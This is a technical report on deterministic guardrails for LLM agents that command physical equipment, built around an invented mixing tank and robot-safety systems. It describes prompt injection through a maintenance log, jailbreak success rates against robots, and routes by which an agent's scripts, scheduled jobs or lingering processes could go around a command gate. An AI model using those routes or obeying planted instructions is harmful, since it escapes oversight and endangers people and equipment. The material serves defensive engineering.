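# Deterministic guardrails for LLM agents that control physical systems

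## What a deterministic guardrail does in a system that moves machines

A deterministic guardrail for an LLM agent is rule-based software that runs outside the language model and checks the model's inputs and outputs. The guardrail always returns the same result for the same input. Engineers have a new use for such software because language models now propose commands for physical equipment, including factory machines, power grids, building systems and robots. A bad command can flood a floor or burn out a heater.

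A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. An LLM agent combines such a model with software tools that it can call. The model picks a tool, the surrounding program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is done. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) divides these tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. In the systems this report covers, some of the execution tools send commands to a cyber-physical system, in which computers, sensors and actuators together control a physical process. The sensors measure the process, and actuators such as valves, motors and heaters act on it.

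A small mixing tank, invented for illustration, has an inlet valve, a mixer and an electric heater. It also has a temperature sensor and a level sensor that measures how full the tank is, in percent. Workers empty the tank through a drain that no computer controls. The tank overflows if the valve stays open too long, and the heater overheats if it runs with no liquid around it.

A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs a machine or process, operates the tank's valve, mixer and heater. The machine state is the set of current values of the equipment's variables. The tank has five variables: valve open or closed, mixer on or off, heater on or off, level, and temperature.

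### The route of one command

Suppose an operator types "Warm the batch to 60 degrees." The agent's software combines this sentence with its standing instructions, the latest machine state and any documents the agent has looked up, such as a recipe or a maintenance log, and sends it all to the model as one long text. The input filter is the part of the guardrail that inspects text or data before the model reads it.

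The model replies with text. Software then turns the reply into a structured form that other programs can use, as Xia (2026) describes in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*. For the tank, the result might name a tool, "set temperature target", and a value, 60. This is a proposed command, and the command gate allows or blocks each one before it reaches the equipment.

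A command that passes the guardrail must still reach the machine. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a simulated factory. Each factory module has a small server that offers the module's operations to the agent as tools, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. The agent receives only each tool's name, description and input format. The server holds the machine's network address and converts the tool call into a call in OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation.

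A command may be hard to recognise by the time it reaches a PLC. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with access to PLCs, explains that the same pump command can be a named symbol on one PLC and a numbered register on another. A gate that inspects messages close to the machine therefore needs a list of what each register operates.

In each of its short, repeated scans, the PLC reads the sensors, runs its control program and sends new commands to the actuators. On its next scan it gets the new target of 60 degrees, compares it with the measured temperature and switches the heater on. It may then switch the heater off and on many times without involving the agent. Du and Chan (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, around this division of labour, in which a model revises targets every few seconds or minutes and a controller below it works in milliseconds. In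 such a design, the command gate checks the 60-degree target but not each switching of the heater.

New readings go back to the agent as part of the model's next input, so they pass through the input filter too. At the end, the agent reports to the operator or perhaps writes to a supplier. The disclosure filter removes or blocks sensitive information in these outgoing messages.

This route is unusual in industry. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, sorts industrial computing into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 and PLCs at level 1 up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. LLMs typically run at levels 4 and 5, on data that may come from the plant. An agent that can heat the tank connects those levels to the lowest ones. The guidance also says that LLMs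 "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. A command gate is partly consistent with this advice, because the model only proposes commands and fixed code accepts or rejects them.

### Unsafe commands, injected instructions and leaks

The guardrail is meant to block unsafe commands, resist prompt injection and prevent disclosure. These functions partly overlap, but a guardrail that performs one well may not help at all with another.

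An agent can issue an unsafe command even when no one is attacking it. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, use the term "rogue actions" for anything harmful or unintended that an agent does. In one of their examples, an agent should email Mike but picks the wrong contact. The equivalent in a plant is heating the wrong tank.

Most commands to a machine are safe in some states and dangerous in others. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to "move forward", which is harmless in open space and catastrophic near a cliff. Similarly, switching on the tank's heater is fine when the level is 70 percent and dangerous when it is zero. The gate therefore needs the machine state as well as the command. Sometimes it also needs a prediction, because opening the inlet valve when the level is 95 percent does no immediate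 harm but causes an overflow a little later. A plant model, which simulates the equipment, can supply the prediction. Some papers call this model a digital twin, although Xia uses that term more broadly, for a digital counterpart that stays synchronised with the equipment and also offers functions for operating it.

A gate can make two kinds of error. Its unsafe-release rate is the share of truly unsafe commands that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of truly safe commands that it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a gate that blocks every command has an unsafe-release rate of zero but also prevents the tank from being heated. Designers also have to decide what the gate does when a check returns an error or gives an inconclusive result, for example because the level reading is missing. A gate that fails closed blocks the command in these cases.

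Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker gets the text into the user's input, and indirect when the text arrives in data the agent reads. In the tank example, an attacker might write in the maintenance log that the agent should open the inlet valve and ignore the level. This can work because current LLMs do not strictly separate the instructions in a prompt from the outside material in it, as Díaz and colleagues explain.

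The input filter is meant to catch the planted line before the model reads it. If it misses the line, the command gate can still limit the damage, because it checks the valve command against the level regardless of why the model proposed it. But the gate only blocks commands that break its rules, so an attacker who asks for a temperature that is safe but wrong for the product can still ruin the batch. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks that plant a false value instead of an instruction, which a filter that searches for instructions would miss.

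An agent can also leak information without moving anything. CISA lists network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams among the data that have lasting value to attackers, and warns that live measurements such as temperatures and flow rates can reveal what a plant is doing. An agent that emails a supplier about a sticking valve might include the recipe or the PLC's network address. The command gate can't stop that email because it contains no equipment command, so the disclosure filter has to.

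CISA uses "safety" only for physical safety, and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Unsafe commands fall under safety and leaks under security. Prompt injection is a security breach that can lead to a physical accident.

### What "deterministic" promises

In its simplest form, a command gate is a function that takes a command and a machine state and returns "allow" or "block". The same pair always produces the same result, so a repeated command can get a different result only if the machine state has changed. By contrast, CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into how an LLM generates text, so the same prompt doesn't always produce the same response.

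Because the check is repeatable, an engineer investigating an accident can feed the logged command and readings into the same version of the code and get the same verdict. She can also read the rule that produced it. Díaz and colleagues describe this kind of check, which Google calls a policy engine, as "testable and auditable". In their example, a rule blocks a shopping agent from making any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm one between $100 and $500.

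A guardrail can be repeatable without being inspectable. A neural network with fixed settings can return the same score for the same text every time, but nobody can find the reason for that score by reading the network's millions of parameters. Rule-based code is both repeatable and inspectable, at least while the rules stay short enough for people to follow.

A deterministic guardrail enforces its rules even when they are wrong. If an engineer types a limit of 95 degrees where the process needs 59, the guardrail will enforce 95. It also applies those rules to false inputs. If a level sensor is stuck at 70 percent, the guardrail will approve the heater in an empty tank every time. This is one reason a plant still needs protection that works without the agent or the guardrail, such as a thermal cut-out on the heater. Díaz and colleagues add that a fixed rule can block a legitimate action,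 or allow a harmful one, in circumstances its author did not foresee. An attacker who finds such a gap can use it repeatedly, but once an engineer finds it, they can close it and replay the case to confirm that it is gone.

### Training, instructions and guard models

Two other common ways to restrain an agent work on the model itself. One is safety training, which adjusts the model so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. In one form, adversarial training, developers show the model many examples of attacks and train it to ignore or flag them. Safety training makes harmful actions less likely but not impossible. Huang and colleagues describe a particular risk for models that control machines, which is that a model may refuse a request in words and still generate the commands that carry it out.

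Prompt instructions are easier to add than deterministic guardrails. A developer writes "never heat an empty tank" into the agent's standing instructions and hopes that the model complies. But this sentence sits in the same prompt as the maintenance log and any text an attacker has inserted. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) recommends prompt-level measures, such as labels that mark where a text came from, but holds that separation within the prompt is not a complete security boundary and does not replace enforcement from outside.

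Guard models come closest to a deterministic guardrail, since they too can check the agent's inputs and outputs. A guard model is a second AI model, often a small classifier, that looks for signs of attack or danger. It can recognise patterns that rule writers didn't think to list. But a novel attack can fool it in ways that are hard to predict, so Díaz and colleagues consider such defences inadequate on their own where actions are critical or irreversible. They recommend using both layers, which seems right for the tank. Code is better than any model at checking whether liquid covers the heater, because the check only compares a reading with a number. The guard model is more useful for judging whether a supplier's email is trying to manipulate the agent, which short rules do badly.

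### Interlocks, simplex and shields

The command gate resembles older mechanisms in machine engineering, such as the interlock, a rule or device that prevents an operation unless stated conditions hold. For example, an interlock keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) mentions a similar device, the circuit breaker, which acts when the current leaves its normal range.

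The simplex architecture was developed because factories were afraid to change their software. In one reported case, a plant manager refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the PLC code had stopped production. Simplex lets a new, complex and untrusted controller run the plant, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller if the complex one is about to push the plant beyond the region where the simple one can keep it stable.

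Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item, and then run an easy check that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The combination always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is faulty. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the 747's older control laws, can handle.

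Such guardrails belong to a wider family of mechanisms called run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a mechanism that takes the state *x* and the desired input *u*<sub>des</sub> from the main controller and produces the actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must keep the system safe and, within that constraint, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as it can. A system is safe only if it is within its limits now and can stay within them. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything, because no brake can stop it in time.

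*u*<sub>act</sub> is guaranteed safe only according to a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when reality differs significantly from the model. Simplex protects the plant only if the simple controller and the decision module themselves run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains.

Shielding applies a similar idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The shield can either limit the learner to safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. Both methods have counterparts for LLM agents. Köhle and colleagues remove tools that make no sense in the current state before each call to the model,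 and a command gate checks the model's choice afterwards, although it need not supply a replacement.

Alshiekh and colleagues' worked example is a hot-water tank. It holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, perhaps with no outflow, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If a worker fitted a wider pipe that let in 3 litres per second, the same shield would permit an overflow, because the guarantee holds only for a tank that behaves as the model assumes.

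*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies this work to LLM agents and treats their guardrails as safety filters in the control engineer's sense. This makes sense even when the agent is under attack. *S3A* (2012) had already used simplex against malware in the complex controller, because the safety check does not rely on that controller being sound. But these older mechanisms all compare an action with a physical state. They don't handle maintenance logs or messages to suppliers, so they can serve as a model for the command gate but offer very little for the input filter or the disclosure filter.

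## Writing rules that a program can check

A command gate is only as good as its rules, and people who write rules from memory tend to list the accidents they have already seen. Hazard analysis is more systematic because engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists its four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses.

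For the mixing tank, the hazards are an overflow, a heater running dry and boiling liquid.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The controller may fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, brake too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. According to the handbook, there are no other kinds, although a command given when unsafe can be wrong in several ways, such as braking too hard or on only one side.

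| Kind of unsafe command | Example for the tank | Can a gate that only blocks prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A worker drains the tank during heating, and the agent does not turn the heating off | No |
| Given when unsafe | The agent starts heating an empty tank | Yes |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent starts heating before the mixer has run | Yes if the command is too early, no if it is too late |
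| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent leaves the inlet valve open after the tank is full | It can block an early stop but cannot supply a missing one |

The heating command is safe when the gate allows it, but heating becomes unsafe when the worker drains the tank. The gate then has no new command to reject, so a filter that can only block commands cannot solve this, however good its rules are.

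Similarly, if "open valve" and "close valve" are separate commands, a valve stays open too long when the "close valve" command comes late or never. Engineers can fix this by giving the agent the command "open the inlet valve for *n* seconds" instead and having a timer in the PLC close the valve. For the drained tank, the heater's thermal cut-out has to turn the heater off.

Each entry in an STPA list names the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most to a rule writer because it becomes the condition in the rule. For example, "The agent starts heating while the level is below 30 percent" translates almost directly into code. According to the handbook, the context should be the true state of the equipment, not what a controller believes about it. However, a gate can detect that state only through its sensors.

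The handbook also advises keeping an entry even when a safeguard already exists. The tank needs a rule against heating it empty even if the heater has a thermal cut-out.

### The tank's rule sheet

Setting a temperature target starts the heating. The gate always lets the agent turn the heating off, close the valve early, or switch the mixer on or off. It checks the other commands against these rules and blocks any command not on the sheet.

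| Type of rule | Command | The gate allows it only if |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range | Set temperature target to *T* | *T* is between 20 and 70 degrees |
| Allowed range | Open valve for *n* seconds | *n* is at most 30 |
| Interlock | Set temperature target | the level is at least 30 percent |
| Interlock | Open valve | the level is at most 85 percent and the heating is off |
| Rate limit | Open valve | the valve has been closed for at least 60 seconds |
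| Sequence rule | Set temperature target | the mixer has run for two minutes since the valve last opened |

The numbers depend on one another. Suppose the inlet raises the level by at most one percentage point every three seconds. Thirty seconds then add at most 10 points, so a filling that starts at 85 percent ends at 95 or below. But if the level reading takes up to a minute to settle, then without the rate limit an agent could open the valve twice in quick succession, have the second command checked against the old reading of 85, and fill the tank to 105 percent.

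The sequence rule is there because fresh, cold liquid can sit in a layer around the temperature sensor while the liquid near the heater boils. The gate can't check this rule from the machine state alone. If the mixer is off, it may have finished its two minutes or never started. The gate therefore has to remember something, and engineers can draw that memory as an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the events that lead from one state to another:

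```
                   mixer has run for 2 minutes
  +-----------+  ------------------------------>  +-----------+
  |  UNMIXED  |                                   |   MIXED   |
  +-----------+  <------------------------------  +-----------+
    (start)                valve opens

  set temperature target:                set temperature target:
  BLOCK                                  ALLOW, if the other rules

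also allow it
```

The automaton starts in UNMIXED, so a gate that loses its stored state in a restart fails closed. The diagram also shows a gap. If the tank is already heating when the valve opens, the automaton moves to UNMIXED, but the heater keeps running without another command from the agent. The interlock on the valve therefore requires the heating to be off.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

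In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider uses automata of this kind to work out which rules a monitor can enforce. His example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and one for "file read", and the second has no arrow for sending. Schneider's monitor watches a program's steps, with no information about what the program would do later, and terminates the program when its next step would break a rule.

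A monitor that checks a rule during a run can use only the steps taken so far. It can stop the run at the tenth step only if those ten steps already break the rule. So every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, and no later step may undo it. Rules like this are called safety properties. They state that something never happens, such as "the valve never opens above 85 percent."

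A liveness property states that something eventually happens, such as "the batch eventually reaches 60 degrees". A batch that has been at 20 degrees for an hour could still reach 60 later, so a monitor can never report a violation. Schneider shows that monitors that can only halt a program can't enforce such rules. One of his examples is the rule that no user is denied a resource forever, which becomes a safety property if it includes a maximum waiting time.

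But a deadline doesn't always make a rule enforceable. Schneider notes that some safety properties can't be enforced either, and "the valve never stays open for more than 30 seconds" is an example. The gate can detect that the time is up and halt the agent, but the valve stays open. The gate can block the agent's actions but can't stop time from passing, so the tank needs the timer in the PLC.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* studies stronger monitors, which can also insert actions or suppress individual ones without ending the program. A guardrail with this power could turn off the heating when a worker drains the tank. But it would then be a controller, and its own commands would need a hazard analysis because, although turning off a heater is usually harmless, other commands, such as turning off a cooling pump, may not be.

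Schneider's analysis implies that if each monitor enforces one rule, together they enforce all the rules, so an engineer can write and test the tank's rules one at a time. It also follows that a monitor enforcing a strict rule enforces any looser rule that the strict one implies. For example, lowering the valve limit from 85 to 80 percent can't cause an overflow, but it raises the false-block rate.

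### Grounding general rules in a robot's surroundings

The tank stays where it is, so an engineer can name its parts in the rules. But a mobile robot may enter buildings its programmers have never seen, and a rule such as "do not physically harm anyone" contains nothing a program can look up. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second LLM to turn such general rules into specific ones.

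An engineer first gives RoboGuard the general rules and a list of the robot's functions. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map of regions and objects. The second LLM receives the rules, the function list and the map, but never the user's prompt, so a malicious prompt that works on the planning model can't reach this one directly.

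The second LLM reasons through each rule and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. If the map contains a person, it might write `G(!goto(person_1))`, where `G` means "always" and `!` means "not". For a doorway, it might write `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`, where `F` means "eventually", so a robot that goes to the doorway must later leave it.

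Ordinary code then converts the constraints into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, one step at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot gets the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a failed plan is repaired to follow the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns the safety specification in place of the plan.

Schneider's monitor could not enforce the doorway constraint because the constraint contains the word "eventually". RoboGuard can check it because RoboGuard has a complete, finite plan before the robot moves, and Schneider's result does not cover mechanisms that have information about the future. But the check only establishes that the plan includes leaving the doorway, so a robot whose battery dies there will still block the doorway.

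Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching a person. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack. The most successful attack was RoboPAIR, in which an LLM keeps rewriting a harmful request until the robot's planner complies. It produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3 percent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 percent with it. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without RoboGuard. In a smaller test of 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

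The paper's headline figure, a fall in the attack success rate from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, applies to attacks prepared without access to RoboGuard. The rate was 2.5 percent when the attacker could practise against the guarded robot, and 5.2 percent when the attacker could also see the map and the constraints. Even 5.2 percent is far below 92 percent, but an attacker who learns the rules can find some of the gaps in them.

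### Hazards that no rule mentions

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* that constraint checking catches only what an engineer thought to check and is "structurally blind to everything else". Their example is the command "bring the bottle to the person", which breaks no rule even though nobody has said what is in the bottle.

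SafeGate, a system by Obi and colleagues, looks for hazards before the robot makes a plan. An LLM examines the command, the surroundings and the user for four categories of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Obi and colleagues adapted these categories from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery. Consequential hazards are dangers that remain after an action succeeds, such as an object left on the floor that someone may trip over. The LLM also lists missing information and marks which of it is critical.

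SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that a person wrote in advance. Deterministic code goes through the following rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
2. Ask the user if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Hold the command if a hazard has no template, until someone adds one.
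4. Ask the user if critical information is missing or if the LLM is unsure about a critical hazard.
5. Otherwise, authorise the command.

SafeGate gives each authorised command a "contract" made from the templates. The contract contains conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot at once. SafeGate checks the robot's plan against the contract by working out the state after each step, such as where objects are and which are hot. It uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. A monitor checks the contract again during execution and blocks all further actions after a violation.

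Obi and colleagues compared the decision stage with four alternatives on a benchmark of 230 tasks. SELP is another system that checks robot plans against constraints. In the false-block rates below, a request for clarification counts as a block.

| System | Unsafe-release rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 0% | 88.0% |
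| SELP | 26% | 14.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 25.3% |

RoboGuard does much worse here than in its own evaluation, where its developers mostly used openly malicious requests. Many of the SafeGate tasks are dangerous because of a detail in the situation. Because the tests differ, both sets of results can be right, but neither gives a general error rate for RoboGuard. Obi and colleagues also built the benchmark themselves, so their tasks may favour the kinds of hazard that SafeGate looks for.

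SafeGate asked for more information in only 28.3 percent of ambiguous tasks, where that was the correct response, compared with 91.3 percent for GPT-4o alone. In a further test with 30 hazardous scenarios in simulated households, SafeGate blocked every command and RoboGuard allowed 28. Because the test had only hazardous scenarios, a gate that blocks everything would also have got a perfect score. The benchmark did not include the contracts or Z3, and Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results from their real robot.

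### Translating the manual in advance

Laboratories and factories already have safety rules, but these are in manuals written for people. LabGuard (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate such rules into a form that a program can check before the robot starts work. No language model runs while the robot is being controlled.

For each sentence, the model fills in a form with fixed fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, it would record the type of rule (chemical incompatibility), the two substances, the relevant actions (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to check, the severity and the response (block). A compiler then turns the form into a small checking program. The compiler rejects forms with missing fields, unknown substances or conditions that it has no code for.

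Yang and colleagues built a dataset of 203 rules, which they expanded to 812 examples by paraphrasing. Their best model reproduced a rule's exact condition only 23.1 percent of the time on rules from a type of source it had not been trained on. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applies to, which helps because a rule that fires at the right moment can often use the standard check for its type.

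In a test on 70 unsafe scenarios, the compiled rules caught 41 when the model had translated them and 54 when they came from forms that people had filled in. Translation errors therefore account for 13 misses. The other 16 scenarios needed checks that LabGuard's rule language didn't have, such as tracking the heat of a chemical reaction. The paper also reports a fall in unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 percent, but this compares a basic translation model with the full system, not an unguarded robot with a guarded one. All the experiments were in simulation.

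### Rules written by people and by models

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a rule language simple enough for people to write directly. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The tank's heating interlock could look like this:

```
rule @heater_needs_liquid
trigger set_temperature_target
check level_below(30)
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent proposes the triggering action, AgentSpec evaluates the check and, if it is true, applies the enforcement. The enforcement can be to stop, ask the user, run a predefined action or ask an LLM to reconsider, though this last option is not deterministic. A change in the environment can also trigger a rule, so AgentSpec could turn the heating off when the level drops, without waiting for the agent.

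Unlike the tank's rule sheet, which lists what is allowed, an AgentSpec rule lists what is forbidden, and an action that matches no rule goes ahead. If a programmer has written `level_below` to return "false" when the level reading is missing, AgentSpec will let the agent heat the tank without that reading. To make the rule fail closed, the programmer has to treat a missing reading as a low one.

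Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot with ten categories of hazardous task. Without the rules, the robot carried out 78.57 percent of the tasks in the worst category, which covered breaking and dropping things. With them, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, prevented 96 hazardous cases. The checks took about a millisecond. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that the rule language can express and enforce these rules, but not that the rules would catch unfamiliar hazards.

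They also adapted existing rules for a self-driving system and tested them in eight scenarios where the car had broken traffic rules or got stuck. One rule increases the distances the car keeps when following, yielding and overtaking if another vehicle is within 10 metres. The car complied in every run.

OpenAI's o1 model then wrote the rules instead. Its rules worked in five of the driving test's eight scenarios. Two failures came from a rule that didn't specify the right behaviour at traffic lights. In the third, the car should have stayed below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the rule applied that limit only in the fast lane. Even some of the successful rules were crude, such as one that made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

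The model's household rules blocked some safe actions and missed some unsafe ones. Asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a plant. A rule about misplacing lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Recall normally means the share of unsafe actions caught, so the rules would have let about 29 percent through. But Wang and colleagues also describe the 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases stopped, which would mean only about 4 percent got through.

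### Does the model bring its errors back in?

These results support the objection that letting one language model write the rules for another seems to defeat the purpose of deterministic code. Engineers add that code because they don't trust a language model's judgment.

RoboGuard's developers accept part of this, stating that the guarantee holds only relative to the constraints that the second LLM produces. When they removed that model's step-by-step reasoning in one test, the attack success rate rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. It reached 25.7 percent when they also made the model's output more random. The checking code was the same throughout, so the extra failures came from worse constraints. In one example without reasoning, the constraints left out the person and banned the robot from the doorway entirely.

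Ravichandran and colleagues reply that the second LLM has an easier job than the planner because it never sees the attacker's prompt. This is a good defense against direct manipulation but not against ordinary mistakes. It also depends on the map, which they acknowledge can be noisy or compromised.

SafeGate gives its model less freedom. People write the safety conditions, the model only identifies hazards, and the system holds a command if a hazard has no template. But a hazard that the model overlooks never reaches the deterministic stage, and if the model misjudges a hazard's severity, that stage receives the wrong rating. Similarly, LabGuard's compiler can reject a form that makes no sense, but not a well-formed rule with the wrong temperature. Rejecting a form also leaves the robot without that rule, so someone needs to notice the rejection and correct the form.

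The best reply is human review. Wang and colleagues intend users to approve generated rules, and Huang and colleagues describe a system, Safety Chip, that translates instructions into constraints people can verify. An engineer reviewing a speed limit for fog would probably notice if it applied to only one lane. But review takes time, so it suits rules that someone writes once and uses for months. Nobody can approve each constraint that RoboGuard generates while the robot is moving.

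For the tank, an LLM can reasonably draft the rule sheet from the equipment manual, as long as an engineer checks each line against the hazard list and the gate loads only the approved version. Some grounding errors are unavoidable for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but its designers can add limits that need no grounding. LabGuard, for example, includes fixed bounds on the robot's joints, speed and working area. In a simulated pouring test with a deliberately weak controller, these bounds alone cut violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per run, more than any other single part of the system.

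## Placing the check so that no command goes around it

Every rule on the tank's sheet works only if the gate receives the command. Suppose the agent has a tool for running Python scripts, which its developers added for plotting temperatures. The agent can then write a script that connects to the PLC and opens the inlet valve. The gate won't block this command because it never receives it.

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" to mean that a system checks every access to every object. For a command gate, this means that every request to an actuator goes through the gate, whichever tool, script or helper program sends it. Any proof that a gate keeps equipment safe assumes complete mediation.

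### Taking the keys away from the agent

The most reliable way to achieve complete mediation is to make the agent unable to operate the equipment directly. The agent's program has no password or certificate for the PLC and no network route to it. It can only send proposals to the gate, a separate program that runs under its own account and holds the credentials.

The gate should also send each approved command itself. If it only returned "allow" and let the agent's program send the command, a compromised program could get approval for 60 degrees and then send 95.

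*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) takes this arrangement from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH has a privileged part and an unprivileged part, so an attacker who takes over the unprivileged part can't perform privileged operations. In Fokou's system, the LLM agent is the unprivileged part, and a separate engine checks and executes its actions.

Fokou tested the engine by sending attacks straight to it instead of through the model, as if someone had already taken over the agent. The engine blocked 98.9 percent of 280 attacks in its default configuration and all of them in its strictest one. The attacks targeted computers, not physical equipment, and some of the engine's checks use AI models. The test also can't show whether a command could get around the engine, because every attack was sent directly to it.

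Withholding credentials only helps if the equipment requires them. Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols, has no passwords in its basic form, so a PLC that uses it may accept commands from any computer that can reach it. In the laboratory trials of *PLCBench*, agents obtained a valid reading from a PLC in 142 episodes, and in 141 of these the PLC also accepted at least one write. This suggests that a PLC with writable variables rarely stops an agent that can already communicate with it.

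Some real plants are just as open. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment was connected to the internet when it should not have been, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated computers. A gate in front of such equipment restrains only the agents that send their commands through it.

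The tank therefore needs a firewall that accepts connections to the PLC only from the gate's computer, so that the agent can't reach the PLC even if it has its address. This is stronger protection than hiding the address from the agent, as a server does in the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, because an agent that can run scripts could search the network for the address.

### What a check can see from each position

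Engineers can put a check in the agent's own program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system, or at the controller.

| Position | What the check can see | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The tool's name, the values and the conversation so far | Whatever scripts and other programs do outside the tool-call mechanism |
| Gateway | The content of each request that passes through it | Direct network connections, and tools that run on the agent's own computer unless someone routes them through the gateway |
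| Operating system | Which program opens which file or contacts which address | The meaning of a command, and anything that happens on other computers |
| Controller | The register and the new value, whoever sent them | The reason for the command, and harm that doesn't involve this controller, such as a leaked recipe |

A check in the agent's program, where rule languages such as AgentSpec usually run, has the most context but is the easiest to bypass. A check at the controller is harder to bypass because it covers commands from the agent's script, the operator's workstation and an engineer's laptop. However, it may receive only "write 1 to register 40", with nothing to indicate which task the command belongs to.

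*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines the first three positions in detail. It lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and eight placements for a check. One placement has no check, three are versions of a gateway, three are inside the agent's program, and one is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request by a program to open a file, start another program or use the network.

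For each path and placement, Toyoda and colleagues worked out whether the check would evaluate the action, the action would bypass the check, or something else, such as a firewall, would prevent the action. In some cases the answer depends on how the owner has set up the system.

By this analysis, the simplest gateway evaluates only one of the 15 paths, and the permission check built into an agent's program evaluates five. A kernel check can evaluate 13. It can't see tools whose whole effect stays in the memory of the agent's program, and it may or may not see scheduled jobs. Five paths bypass every placement above the kernel:

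| Path | What it could look like at the tank |
|---|---|
| A tool's own code acts directly on the operating system | A plotting tool overwrites the gate's rule file |
| A helper program on the same computer passes the action on | A script hands "open valve" to a local data-collection service, which forwards it |
| A scheduler runs the action later | The agent schedules a script that opens the valve at 3 a.m. |
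| A program keeps running after the tool call has ended | An approved script waits an hour and then opens the valve |
| A tool server sends a request back to the agent's program | The maintenance-log server asks the agent's model to process a text of the server's choosing |

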